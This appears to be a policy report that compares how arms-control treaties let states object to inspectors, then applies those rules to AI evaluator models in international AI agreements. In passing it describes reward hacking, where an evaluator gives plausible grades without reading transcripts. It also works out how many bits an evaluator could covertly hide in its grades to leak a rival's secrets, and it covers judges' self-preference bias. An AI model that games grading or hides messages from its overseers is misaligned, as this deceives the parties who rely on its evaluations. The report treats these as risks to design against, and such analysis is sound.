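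Iran objected to the inspectors' "continued designation" in a letter dated 14 August, saying they had broken the safeguards agreement. The agency called both experienced but did not publish their nationalities. It considered their removal unjustified because the pages, which described part of the plant's interior, contained nothing that compromised its security, so the incident had not breached confidentiality.

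Iran had a better case here than in 2023. The inspectors had made a mistake with sensitive documents, and a government may reasonably want to decide for itself which details of an underground plant are harmless. But permanently removing the inspectors was a severe response to a mistake that the agency admitted and corrected within two weeks.

The timing also raises doubts. Iran waited 79 days after the agency's letter before objecting. During that time Israel and the United States had bombed Fordow, the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran, and the Iranian parliament had passed a law suspending cooperation. On the day it objected, Iran also sent the agency a draft of new terms for inspections. Iran may have objected then because the complaint about the pages was useful in that negotiation. It may equally have objected because the war had made it more worried about who had seen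 the inside of Fordow. The objection had no immediate effect on inspections, since the agency could not visit Fordow anyway.

Iran gave a specific reason, so the agency could answer it with specific facts. But there was no independent body to decide between them, and the inspectors lost their designations whether or not the reason was good.

### How Iran chose whom to refuse

Retaliation is the best-supported explanation for the 2023 removals, because Iran's mission said they were a response to political action by European states. The timing of the removals also fits, as does the timing of the objections in 2007 and December 2024. Inspectors can do nothing to avoid this kind of objection. For example, better conduct by the French and German inspectors would not have changed how their governments behaved in Vienna.

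Whether Iran targeted inspectors for their skill is harder to establish. The inspectors it removed in 2023 were among the IAEA's best enrichment experts, and the agency also described those involved in 2024 and 2025 as experienced. But nationality and skill overlap, because France and Germany are among the few countries that operate large centrifuge plants, so their citizens are more likely than most to have learned the technology before joining the IAEA. If Iran wanted only to punish France and Germany, it could still have removed a disproportionate number of enrichment experts without intending to.

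Personnel records, which are confidential, could help show whether Iran chose inspectors by nationality or by skill. If it went only by nationality, it should also have removed French and German inspectors who knew little about enrichment. Choosing only by skill should have led it to remove experts from other countries as well. Iran may have considered both, first choosing countries it wanted to punish and then removing the inspectors from those countries whom it least wanted in its plants.

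The agency has not published the size of its core group, how many inspectors "several" refers to, or how many French and German inspectors Iran still accepts. The nationalities of the removed inspectors are also uncertain. Tasnim mentioned French and German inspectors, but Iran's mission later wrote of inspectors from three European states, which would include the United Kingdom. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has since trained replacements, or what the removed experts might have noticed. To judge the damage, they have to rely on the agency, which says it was serious, and Iran, which says it was minor, and both have an interest in their own version.

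Refusing inspectors also helped Iran bargain. Removing them did Iran little harm, and the agency then wanted something that only Iran could grant. Iran offered to consider four inspectors in November 2024, withdrew the offer in December, and told the agency in June 2025 that it was ready to accept new designations. Iran may not have planned to bargain this way when it removed the experts in 2023. It had enough reason to retaliate, and it may have discovered their bargaining value afterwards.

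### Refusing all inspectors

Since June 2025 the main dispute has been about access to sites more than the choice of inspectors. Inspections stopped when Israel attacked on 13 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its staff for their safety, not because Iran had objected to any of them. On 2 July Iran enacted its law suspending cooperation, and since then it has decided site by site where inspectors may go.

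Article 9 allows Iran to reject individual inspectors but not to close a plant to all of them, and Iran has not based its refusal of access on that article. If Iran rejects one inspector, the agency can propose another, but a replacement does not help when Iran bars everyone. In September 2025, the agency had 122 inspectors whom Iran had formally accepted, but none could enter an enrichment plant.

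Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections that month. According to the IAEA's November 2025 report on the agreement, by mid-November inspectors had returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but to none of the bombed ones. Iran told the agency that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. Grossi maintained that the safeguards agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it under any circumstances.

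The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After peace talks in June, US Vice-President J.D. Vance said Iran would let inspectors return. AFP's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites* reports that Iran's foreign ministry contradicted him the next day, saying there were no plans to inspect the bombed sites. In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

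Iran argues that normal inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The attacks did interrupt the inspections, and the agency has acknowledged that they created an unprecedented situation. But the attacks alone do not explain why Iran was still refusing a visit in November 2026. The four Western governments told the Board on 19 November that, by Grossi's account, no technical obstacle remained and his inspectors were ready to go (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

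Grossi told the same meeting that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the last quarter had been at Bushehr. That plant runs on fuel that Russia has already enriched, so even if Iran readmitted the enrichment experts it removed in 2023, their expertise would be of little use there.

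## How other inspection regimes limit objections

The IAEA's agreements let a state refuse any inspector without giving a reason, even one it has already accepted. Several other arms control treaties restrict objections more tightly, and the UN Security Council did not allow Iraq to object to any inspector.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Part II of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspectorate sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. The state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to object in writing. Anyone it has not refused by then counts as designated. The state does not have to give a reason for an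 objection.

This rule resembles the one in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, but it has a shorter deadline and a loophole the Protocol lacks. The 30 days start when the state acknowledges the list, so a government that never acknowledged it could argue that the period had not begun.

The larger difference concerns inspectors the state has already accepted. The state can still object to them, but an objection takes effect only 30 days after the inspectorate receives it. Once the inspectorate has announced an inspection, the state may not seek the removal of anyone named on the team. The state learns who is on the team from that announcement, when it is already too late to have any of them removed.

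Suppose a government objects on 1 May to an inspector who has been asking awkward questions about a pesticide plant. Her designation lasts another 30 days, until 31 May. If the inspectorate announces a visit to the plant on 20 May and names her, she can go. Under the IAEA's 1972 template, the objection would have kept her out. The annex does not specify what happens if her designation expires during the visit, but the ban on removing team members suggests that she may finish the inspection.

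The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a stronger version of the IAEA's clause on repeated refusals. A state must accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate its teams. If the Director-General believes that refusals prevent this "or otherwise" hamper the inspectorate's work, he must refer the matter to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. Because the clause covers any harm to the work and not just a shortage of people, one refusal can be enough, even if the state still accepts dozens of other inspectors. A cautious Director-General could still avoid a confrontation by not forming the opinion that requires a referral. The annex gives the Council no specific power to overrule a refusal.

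States can still keep inspectors out by refusing them visas. The annex requires states to give inspectors multiple-entry visas within 30 days of acknowledging the list. But in 2021 Syria refused a visa to the lead technical expert of an OPCW team investigating gaps in its chemical weapons declaration. The OPCW would not hold a full round of consultations without its expert, and the next full round did not take place until late 2023.

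### Inspectors from the rival state

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Under both treaties, the two sides inspected each other instead of relying on an international inspectorate. Each side's inspectors had to be its own citizens, so a right to refuse inspectors because of their nationality would have let either side refuse all of them.

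Under the INF Treaty, each side proposed up to 200 inspectors for short visits. The other side had 20 days to notify its agreement to each one, and the treaty's inspection protocol gave no grounds for withholding that agreement. The inspected side could later request an inspector's removal from the list if it determined that the inspector had broken the inspection rules, had committed a crime on its territory, or had ever been sentenced for a crime or expelled. The inspecting side then had to remove the name immediately and bring the inspector home if already in the country.

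Inspectors who stayed for long periods had less protection against rejection. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Either government could refuse a proposed resident inspector within 20 days simply by declaring that person unacceptable.

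Under New START, a government could object to an inspector only if the person was under indictment on its territory, or if it had previously convicted the person, expelled them, or had them removed for breaking the inspection rules. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* also let it remove an accepted inspector for any of these reasons or for a new breach of the rules.

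Pilots and other aircrew had no such protection, and either government could refuse them as unacceptable. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, had made the same distinction and grouped resident monitors with aircrew. The negotiators may have reasoned that refusing a pilot does little harm to verification, because another pilot can fly the plane.

New START's grounds for rejecting inspectors were less objective than they looked, because the inspected government decided for itself whether an inspector had broken the rules and controlled its own indictments and expulsions. Governments often expel diplomats during political disputes, so a former embassy official could be rejected as an inspector for reasons unrelated to inspections.

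Reciprocity probably restrained abuse more than the wording did. If Moscow struck American names from the list, Washington could look for grounds to strike Russian ones. A state that refuses an IAEA inspector faces no such retaliation, because the agency has no sites that the state wants to inspect.

These limits could not keep inspections going when one side wanted to stop them. Visits under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, as the United States tried to restart them, Russia blocked them without objecting to any American inspector. It exempted all its sites under a clause meant for exceptional circumstances such as a natural disaster. It argued that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States.

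### The test-ban treaty's nationality rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, so no state has used its objection rules in a real inspection. Its protocol, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), repeats most of the chemical weapons rules, including the 30-day deadline, the delay before a later objection takes effect, the ban on removing team members and, with small changes, the referral clause. But it requires visas much sooner, within 48 hours of an application or on the team's arrival.

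The protocol also excludes some inspectors by nationality. An inspection follows a request from a member state that suspects a nuclear test, and no national of the requesting state or the inspected state may join the team. The accused government therefore does not have to object to its accuser's citizens. The exclusion applies only to that inspection, so the same people can take part in the next one if a different state requests it.

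The rule partly protects an inspected state against a hostile government without letting the inspected state choose which governments count as hostile. The requesting state may still propose an observer, who watches the inspection but does not conduct it.

| | If the state does not reply | Deadline | Reason required | Timing limit | Replacement | Remedy for harmful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
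| Chemical weapons | The inspector counts as designated | 30 days after the state acknowledges the list | No | No removal once the inspectorate announces an inspection; other removals take effect after 30 days | New names go through the same procedure | The Director-General must refer them to the Executive Council |
| INF, short visits | Unclear, since each side has to notify its agreement | 20 days | Yes, for later removal | None; the inspecting side strikes the name immediately | The inspecting side amends its list | None specific to objections |
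| INF, residents | Acceptance, by implication | 20 days | No, for the first refusal; yes, for later removal | None; the inspecting side strikes the name immediately | The inspecting side amends its list | None specific to objections |
| New START | Unclear, since each side notifies its agreement | Before visas fall due, 30 days after the first exchange of lists | Yes, from a fixed list | None; the inspecting side recalls the inspector promptly | The inspecting side amends its list | None specific to objections |
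| Test ban | The inspector counts as accepted | 30 days after the state acknowledges the list | No | Same as for chemical weapons | New names go through the same procedure | The Director-General must refer them to the Executive Council |

The two multilateral treaties limit when a state can object but not on what grounds, while the American-Russian treaties mainly limit the grounds. None of them requires a neutral body to confirm that an objection is justified before it takes effect.

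### Who inspects whom

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden have compiled data on arms control agreements, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes. One dataset covers verification mechanisms, the arrangements in each treaty for checking that states comply. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, used it to find out who does the inspecting in 99 mechanisms from 31 agreements. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues also count 99 mechanisms but attribute them to 33 treaties.)

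The parties inspect each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms from bilateral agreements (95 per cent) and in 53 per cent of the 38 from multilateral agreements. A body created by the treaty carries out the inspections in 26 per cent of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body does so in the remaining 21 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states use such institutions because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and because states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

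Institutions matter most when one state suspects another of cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, which deal with such suspicions, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Institutions also tend to get access to whole areas, while states that inspect each other more often get close access to particular items. That may help explain why the United States and Russia could tolerate each other's inspectors, since an escorted visitor who may measure one missile learns less than one who may explore a whole site.

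Neither analysis reports whether an inspected state could refuse an inspector. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) describes a six-variable score for the intensity of verification. The variables include depth of access and inspectors' independence, but none covers objections. The IAEA and the OPCW both count as institutional inspectors, although their rules on late objections differ. The figures also cannot show how often states refused inspectors, or whether those refused were the most skilled, because they describe only what treaties provide for.

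A classification by institution can also hide who employs the inspectors. In Iraq, many members of a UN inspectorate were on loan from governments.

### Iraq expels the Americans

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that this happened, and left nuclear work to the IAEA. Iraq had no negotiated veto over inspectors. A monitoring plan the Council approved in October 1991 required it to accept UNSCOM's inspectors unconditionally.

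The UN Security Council would not lift its oil embargo until UNSCOM confirmed that Iraq had disarmed. By 1997, Iraq was accusing the Americans on UNSCOM's teams of spying and of prolonging the inspections to keep the sanctions in place. The Council was also divided. When it threatened on 23 October to ban Iraqi officials from travelling if Iraq kept obstructing inspections, five members abstained, including China, France and Russia.

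Six days later, Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM. It gave those in the country a week to leave and demanded that UNSCOM stop using American U-2 reconnaissance planes. UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, refused to replace the Americans and kept sending teams that included them. Iraqi officials kept blocking those teams.

On 12 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1137, which condemned Iraq, demanded that it reverse its decision, and imposed the travel ban. The next day Iraq expelled the remaining American inspectors, and Butler withdrew nearly all the others rather than let Iraq select his staff by nationality.

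Iraq backed down on 20 November after talks with Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, and the inspectors, including the Americans, returned the next day. The resolution was only one of the pressures on Iraq. The United States had sent more forces to the region, and Russia had promised to work for an end to the sanctions. The dispute interrupted inspections for about three weeks, during which Iraq admitted moving equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring, supposedly to protect it from air strikes.

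The Council got its inspectors back, which the IAEA's Board has not managed with Iran. One reason is that Iraq had no legal right to refuse them, so governments that sympathised with its complaints could still agree that it had broken the rules. But in January 1998 Iraq blocked another team, saying that too many of the members were American or British.

### How US intelligence used the inspections

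Iraq's complaint about spying was at least partly justified. From 1996, UNSCOM secretly eavesdropped on Iraqi security organisations to learn how they hid weapons material. It relied on American, British and Israeli help, and the United States later took control of the operation. In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the eavesdropping for its own purposes.

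That operation had begun as a way of finding hidden weapons, but a second one, which *The Washington Post* revealed in March 1999, had no such justification. UNSCOM had a network of cameras at Iraqi sites and radio relays that sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to the newspaper, US intelligence hid listening equipment in this network and used it for three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Much of the evidence came from unnamed officials, and the US government has not published a full account.

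Iraq had reason to worry about what the United States would do with such information. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included security organisations that UNSCOM had investigated. How much the inspections contributed to the choice of targets is not public, but any government in Iraq's position would assume that they contributed a great deal.

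The episode is strong evidence for a right to object. An obligation to accept every inspector makes sense only if inspectors work only for the inspectorate. In Iraq some did not, and Iraq had no lawful way to act on a suspicion that proved largely correct. Iraq had itself been dishonest, denying until 1995 that it had a biological weapons programme. Its deception made intrusive inspections necessary, but it did not entitle one member of the Council to use them for military intelligence.

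A veto over Americans might have kept out the technicians who installed the equipment, but it might not have solved the problem, because the United States could have recruited people of other nationalities. The right to open and examine UNSCOM's devices would have dealt with the hidden equipment more directly, without removing any inspectors.

The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999 and changed how inspectors were employed. UNMOVIC's staff were UN civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from governments, and the commission had to recruit from as many regions as possible. Iraq still could not veto inspectors, and in 2002 Resolution 1441 let UNMOVIC and the IAEA determine the composition of their own teams. Iraq admitted the inspectors under threat of invasion, so its consent is poor evidence that it trusted the reformed commission.

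### Rules for equipment

Treaties usually have separate rules for inspectors' equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member states approve a list of equipment in advance. The OPCW keeps the devices, calibrates them and protects them against tampering. When a team arrives, the inspected state may check each device against the approved description in the inspectors' presence. It can exclude a device that doesn't match or that lacks the OPCW's authentication, but it has no right to refuse an approved device because it distrusts the manufacturer.

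The test-ban protocol works in much the same way. States can propose devices for the list and supply listed devices, and the specifications for using the equipment must take account of confidentiality. The inspectorate must certify all the equipment the team brings, and the inspected state can exclude only equipment that is uncertified or outside the inspection's mandate. A device from a rival state is therefore acceptable if it passes the same checks as any other.

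The United States and the Soviet Union worried more about hidden functions. Under the INF Treaty, the host country's escorts examined the inspectors' equipment every time it entered the country. Each side had to be satisfied that the equipment could not do anything unconnected with the inspection. If it failed, the escorts locked it away until the team left. Only the escorts could use the inspectors' cameras, and they did so at the inspectors' request. START I went into more detail. The US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an annex to that treaty, allowed each American team five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones.

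Under New START, the two sides presumed that any listed model of device was harmless, though either could argue that a particular device had been modified. A proposed type of inspection aircraft counted as agreed unless the other side objected within ten days. Either side could later add a type to the list or replace one on three months' notice, and a joint commission dealt with any disagreement.

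### An evaluator model as inspector and instrument

An evaluator model is like an instrument in that an inspectorate can store it, copy it exactly and test it before use, so the rules on advance approval and identity checks carry over well. When the parties approve a model, the inspectorate can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspected party computes the hash again before an inspection, and a match shows that the model is the one it approved. No one can verify a human inspector's state of mind in this way. The check also has to cover the model's instructions, tools and the software that runs it, because changing any of these can change what the model does.

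The hash cannot show that the approved model was sound to begin with. A measuring tape has one function and can be checked against another tape, but a language model has so many possible behaviours that no practical set of tests covers them all. For the same reason, a general-purpose model could not meet the INF Treaty's requirement that equipment be incapable of unrelated functions. The inspectorate would have to restrict what the model can send out, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Checks on arrival can establish whether someone has swapped or altered the model, but an inspected party that fears a hidden flaw needs to examine the model before approval.

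Like an inspector, an evaluator model decides what to look for, sees secrets and makes judgements that affect the result. This is a reason to give inspected parties some say over individual models, while treating a model as accepted if they don't object by the deadline. The ban on late removal should also apply, and may matter even more for AI, because a developer watching a test could invent an objection on seeing that the evaluator model was close to finding a violation.

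A breach of the inspection rules is the only one of New START's grounds for removing inspectors that makes sense for a model. The inspectorate could keep a complete log of the model's actions, which would make it easier to establish whether, for example, the model had tried to send out confidential data. The treaty let the inspected side decide whether a breach had occurred, but if both sides had the log, there would be less reason to leave that decision to one of them.

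The protection offered by long inspector lists does not carry over to AI evaluator models. The INF Treaty allowed lists of up to 200 inspectors, and New START allowed 300, so losing one person rarely mattered much. Thousands of copies of an evaluator model would count as one name on a list, so one objection would remove them all. The inspectorate could then have plenty of computing power but no evaluator model that was good at elicitation. The applicable test is therefore the one from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a refusal hampers the work, rather than how many evaluators remain.

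Lists of AI models would also go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the convention's inspection procedures have changed little since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. If member states had to approve every new version at an annual conference, the inspectorate would often use an old evaluator model to test a new target model. New START's procedure for aircraft is a better starting point, although its three months' notice would take up half of a six-month cycle.

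## What reasons a party could have to reject an evaluator model

### What a party would be accepting

A state can identify the IAEA inspector it has accepted by name and passport. An AI model's name is a much less precise identifier, because it is a product name and the developer can use different weights under the same name. An agreement could instead require consent to one exact version of the weights, or to the whole system the inspectorate will run, including the model's instructions, its tools and the surrounding software.

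A party's consent to an evaluator model should cover a specific version, because a later version with the same name may behave differently. In May 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2.5, a programming model built from the same starting weights as its predecessor, Composer 2. Cursor warned that the new version was more prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without really doing it, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). An evaluator model with that tendency might give plausible grades without reading the transcripts properly, so a party that had accepted the earlier version would have good reason to review the new one.

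Developers also withdraw models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI grading, had to change judges partway through because Google's Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. An inspectorate that only rented access to an evaluator model could lose it too, so it would need its own copy of the weights.

With its own copy, the inspectorate can run the hash check described earlier. Some companies already do this with models they don't fully trust. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that DoorDash, an American delivery company that uses Chinese models, checks the model files by hash and treats all their output as untrusted.

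But the same weights can give different results under different instructions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank one another's answers to doctors' questions. When the researchers removed the grading criteria from the instructions, the judges made the same choice between any two answers 91.5 per cent of the time, but reproduced the full ranking of eight only 16.1 per cent of the time. The order of the answers can also change the result. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed judges the same two answers in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4 per cent of cases.

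Parties should therefore accept or refuse the whole system. But every correction to the instructions creates a new system, and a party could object to each one. An agreement would need a faster procedure for small changes than for new weights.

The unit of objection also determines what a single objection excludes. An objection to one exact version excludes every copy of that version, but the developer could retrain the model slightly and offer it again. An objection to the model's name also excludes later versions that nobody has tested yet.

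### Where a model comes from

An evaluator model's origin is the country and developer it comes from, including those of any base model it was built on. The definition includes base models because it would otherwise miss cases like Composer 2.

Cursor presented Composer 2 as its own work in March 2026. Within hours a developer found an internal model name that began with "kimi", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to employees of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights were publicly available. A Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model had gone into that base, and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used it under a commercial arrangement. Cursor's co-founder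 admitted that the company should have mentioned the base from the start. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, so Composer 2 has an American developer and owner but a Chinese base.

If origin were measured by computing power, Composer 2 would be mostly American. That would reassure a party worried about who controls the product today, but would be much less reassuring to one worried that Moonshot hid something in the base model. The definition used here gives the model both American and Chinese origins, and a party that objects to the model should have to explain which origin matters and why.

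South Korea's government ruled on a similar question in January 2026, when it disqualified Naver Cloud from a state contest to build a national AI model because Naver had used encoders from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder converts images or sound into a form that a language model can process. The science ministry required competitors to train their models from scratch, with their own architectures, data and learning processes, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Competitors could use open-source designs, but The Asia Business Daily reports that they had to reset any borrowed weights and retrain them on their own data.

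Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Alibaba's. SemiAnalysis adds in Naver's defence that the encoders are separate neural networks. The ministry was not persuaded, partly because it wanted a model free from outside control or interference, as Bizhankook reports. A strict rule is reasonable for that purpose, but an inspectorate that applied it could disqualify a good evaluator model over a component that plays no part in the grading.

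The Korean case also shows that outsiders can sometimes check a model's origin. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports that someone compared the weights of Naver's image encoder with those of Alibaba's and found a similarity of 99.51 per cent. Outsiders can make this comparison when both sets of weights are public. If a model's weights are secret, the inspectorate would need access to them or would have to trust the developer's declaration.

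Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. US lawmakers accuse Chinese companies of doing this with American models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If they are right, some Chinese models have learned much from American ones without containing any of their weights. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, suspect that most models are related to some degree through distillation or similar training data, and say that how best to measure this is an open question. A legal definition of origin probably has to stop at the base model, because no one can hope to check beyond it.

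Governments already exclude models by origin when they choose their own software. A US order made public in October 2026 bars the Chinese developer DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that in November two House committees proposed extending the ban to all "PRC-developed AI models" in federal systems and contracts. A government can reject software on suspicion alone because it bears most of the harm from a wrong choice. But when an inspected party rejects an evaluator, much of the harm falls on the other parties, so they can fairly ask for a better reason than suspicion.

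### Leakage of secrets

An evaluator model may see the weights, training methods and unreleased abilities of its maker's rival. The inspected party will ask whether any of this could reach the maker.

American politicians have raised the same fear about Chinese models. In 2025 a House committee alleged that DeepSeek's app "siphons data back" to China (The Japan Times, *DeepSeek poses 'profound' security threat, U.S. house panel claims*). A year later the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese law could oblige AI companies to hand over data collected from American customers (Business Standard, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). Both complaints make sense for a service that the Chinese company operates itself, but not much for weights that a customer downloads and runs on its own computers, because weights are a file of numbers and cannot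 transmit anything unless the software around them provides a connection.

The first thing to check about an evaluator model is where it runs. The target model's developer would have good reason to reject it if using it meant sending secrets to a rival company's servers. If the evaluator runs in a sealed data centre, only its report leaves, and the risk depends on how much information the report can contain.

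A count such as "31 of 200 networks" has 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could steal it through such counts. A pass or fail for each of 2,000 transcripts carries up to 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of ordinary text. If the maker of the evaluator model had taught it to hide a message in its grades, that would be enough for a password or a short description of a training trick. A written report of several pages could carry far more. The inspectorate can reduce this risk by limiting the format of the report and who receives it. Human staff who read a sample of transcripts will also learn secrets, but the rules for accepting human inspectors already apply to them.

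The hardware is the weak point. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state might break the chips' protected mode, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips. A Chinese developer told to run an American evaluator model on American chips might have more to fear from the chips than from the model.

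The risk of leaks therefore depends mostly on how the test is set up, which both sides can inspect beforehand. The evaluator's origin matters if its maker also runs the servers, supplied the hardware or receives the detailed results. Otherwise, a party worried about leaks should ask for the test environment to be sealed more tightly, which would protect it against an evaluator model from any country.

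### Biased grading

AI developers often use one model to grade another's output, so researchers have plenty of evidence on how fairly models grade. Most models score their own output somewhat too high, and many do the same for related models.

Ansari and colleagues tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the authorship hidden. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer second and the others ranked it fifth on average, the bias was three places.

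All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. In a repeat of the test with 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations, at four lengths, the average bias fell to about 0.6.

| Judge | Developer | Bias on doctors' questions (places) | Bias on consultations (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 2.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 2.22 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 1.24 | 0.75 |
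| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Alibaba | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 0.32 | 0.22 |

A model's country of origin would be a poor guide to its bias on these tasks. The bias of Google's two models differs by almost a factor of two on the first task, and Qwen 3.5 falls between them. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias shrinks by more than two-thirds from the first task to the second, so an inspectorate would have to measure bias on the kind of test it uses.

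Some of the figures are also hard to compare. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias could hardly have exceeded one place, and it was 0.97. The method also treats the other judges' average ranking as the fair one, so a judge that correctly saw merits in its own answers that the others missed would look biased.

Hiding the models' names does not eliminate self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by about 0.09 places. The judges were probably responding to style or reasoning that resembled their own.

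The same preference extends to other models in the judge's family. Awuni and colleagues ran 9,312 comparisons with four older families of open-weight models, two American (Llama and Gemma) and two Chinese (Qwen and Yi), and no judge graded its own answers. Each family still received more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect persisted after the researchers accounted for human opinions of the answers. Familiarity may partly explain it, since text from their own family was about twice as predictable to the judges, measured per word fragment.

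The study also shows how a careless measurement of bias could get a good evaluator rejected. The obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi look impartial. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst, so Qwen's judge had good reason to prefer its own family's answers. Comparing how different judges treated the same family showed a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. An inspected party that wanted to reject a strong evaluator model could use the first method to exaggerate its bias.

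Models can also resemble each other because of their training data. Li and colleagues trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge them. Each judge favoured the model trained on its own answers. The researchers scored this bias by how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' rates, as a percentage of that average. If one judge gives its student 60 per cent and the other gives that student 40, the average is 50 and the score is 20 per cent. For one type of student model, the score averaged 23.6 per cent. It was about 20 per cent when the training answers came from a model that had itself learned from the judge, and 2.8 to 8.9 per cent when they came from another member of the judge's family. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, the score was close to zero.

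The judge models could not reliably recognise their student models' answers when asked, but a simple classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. Asking an evaluator model whether it is related to its target is therefore not a reliable way to find out, but a separate test might reveal the connection.

Judges also favour unrelated models that happen to resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance by whether two models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In the simplest version of this measure, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually coincide on 91 per cent, their similarity is

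(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The researchers' own version also accounts for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were. They then had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge got higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because similar models tended to be more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen judge passed 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

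Some of this may come from shared mistakes. A judge model without an answer key will mark the target model's wrong answer as correct if it would make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend has continued, an evaluator model from another country will provide less independence than diplomats might expect.

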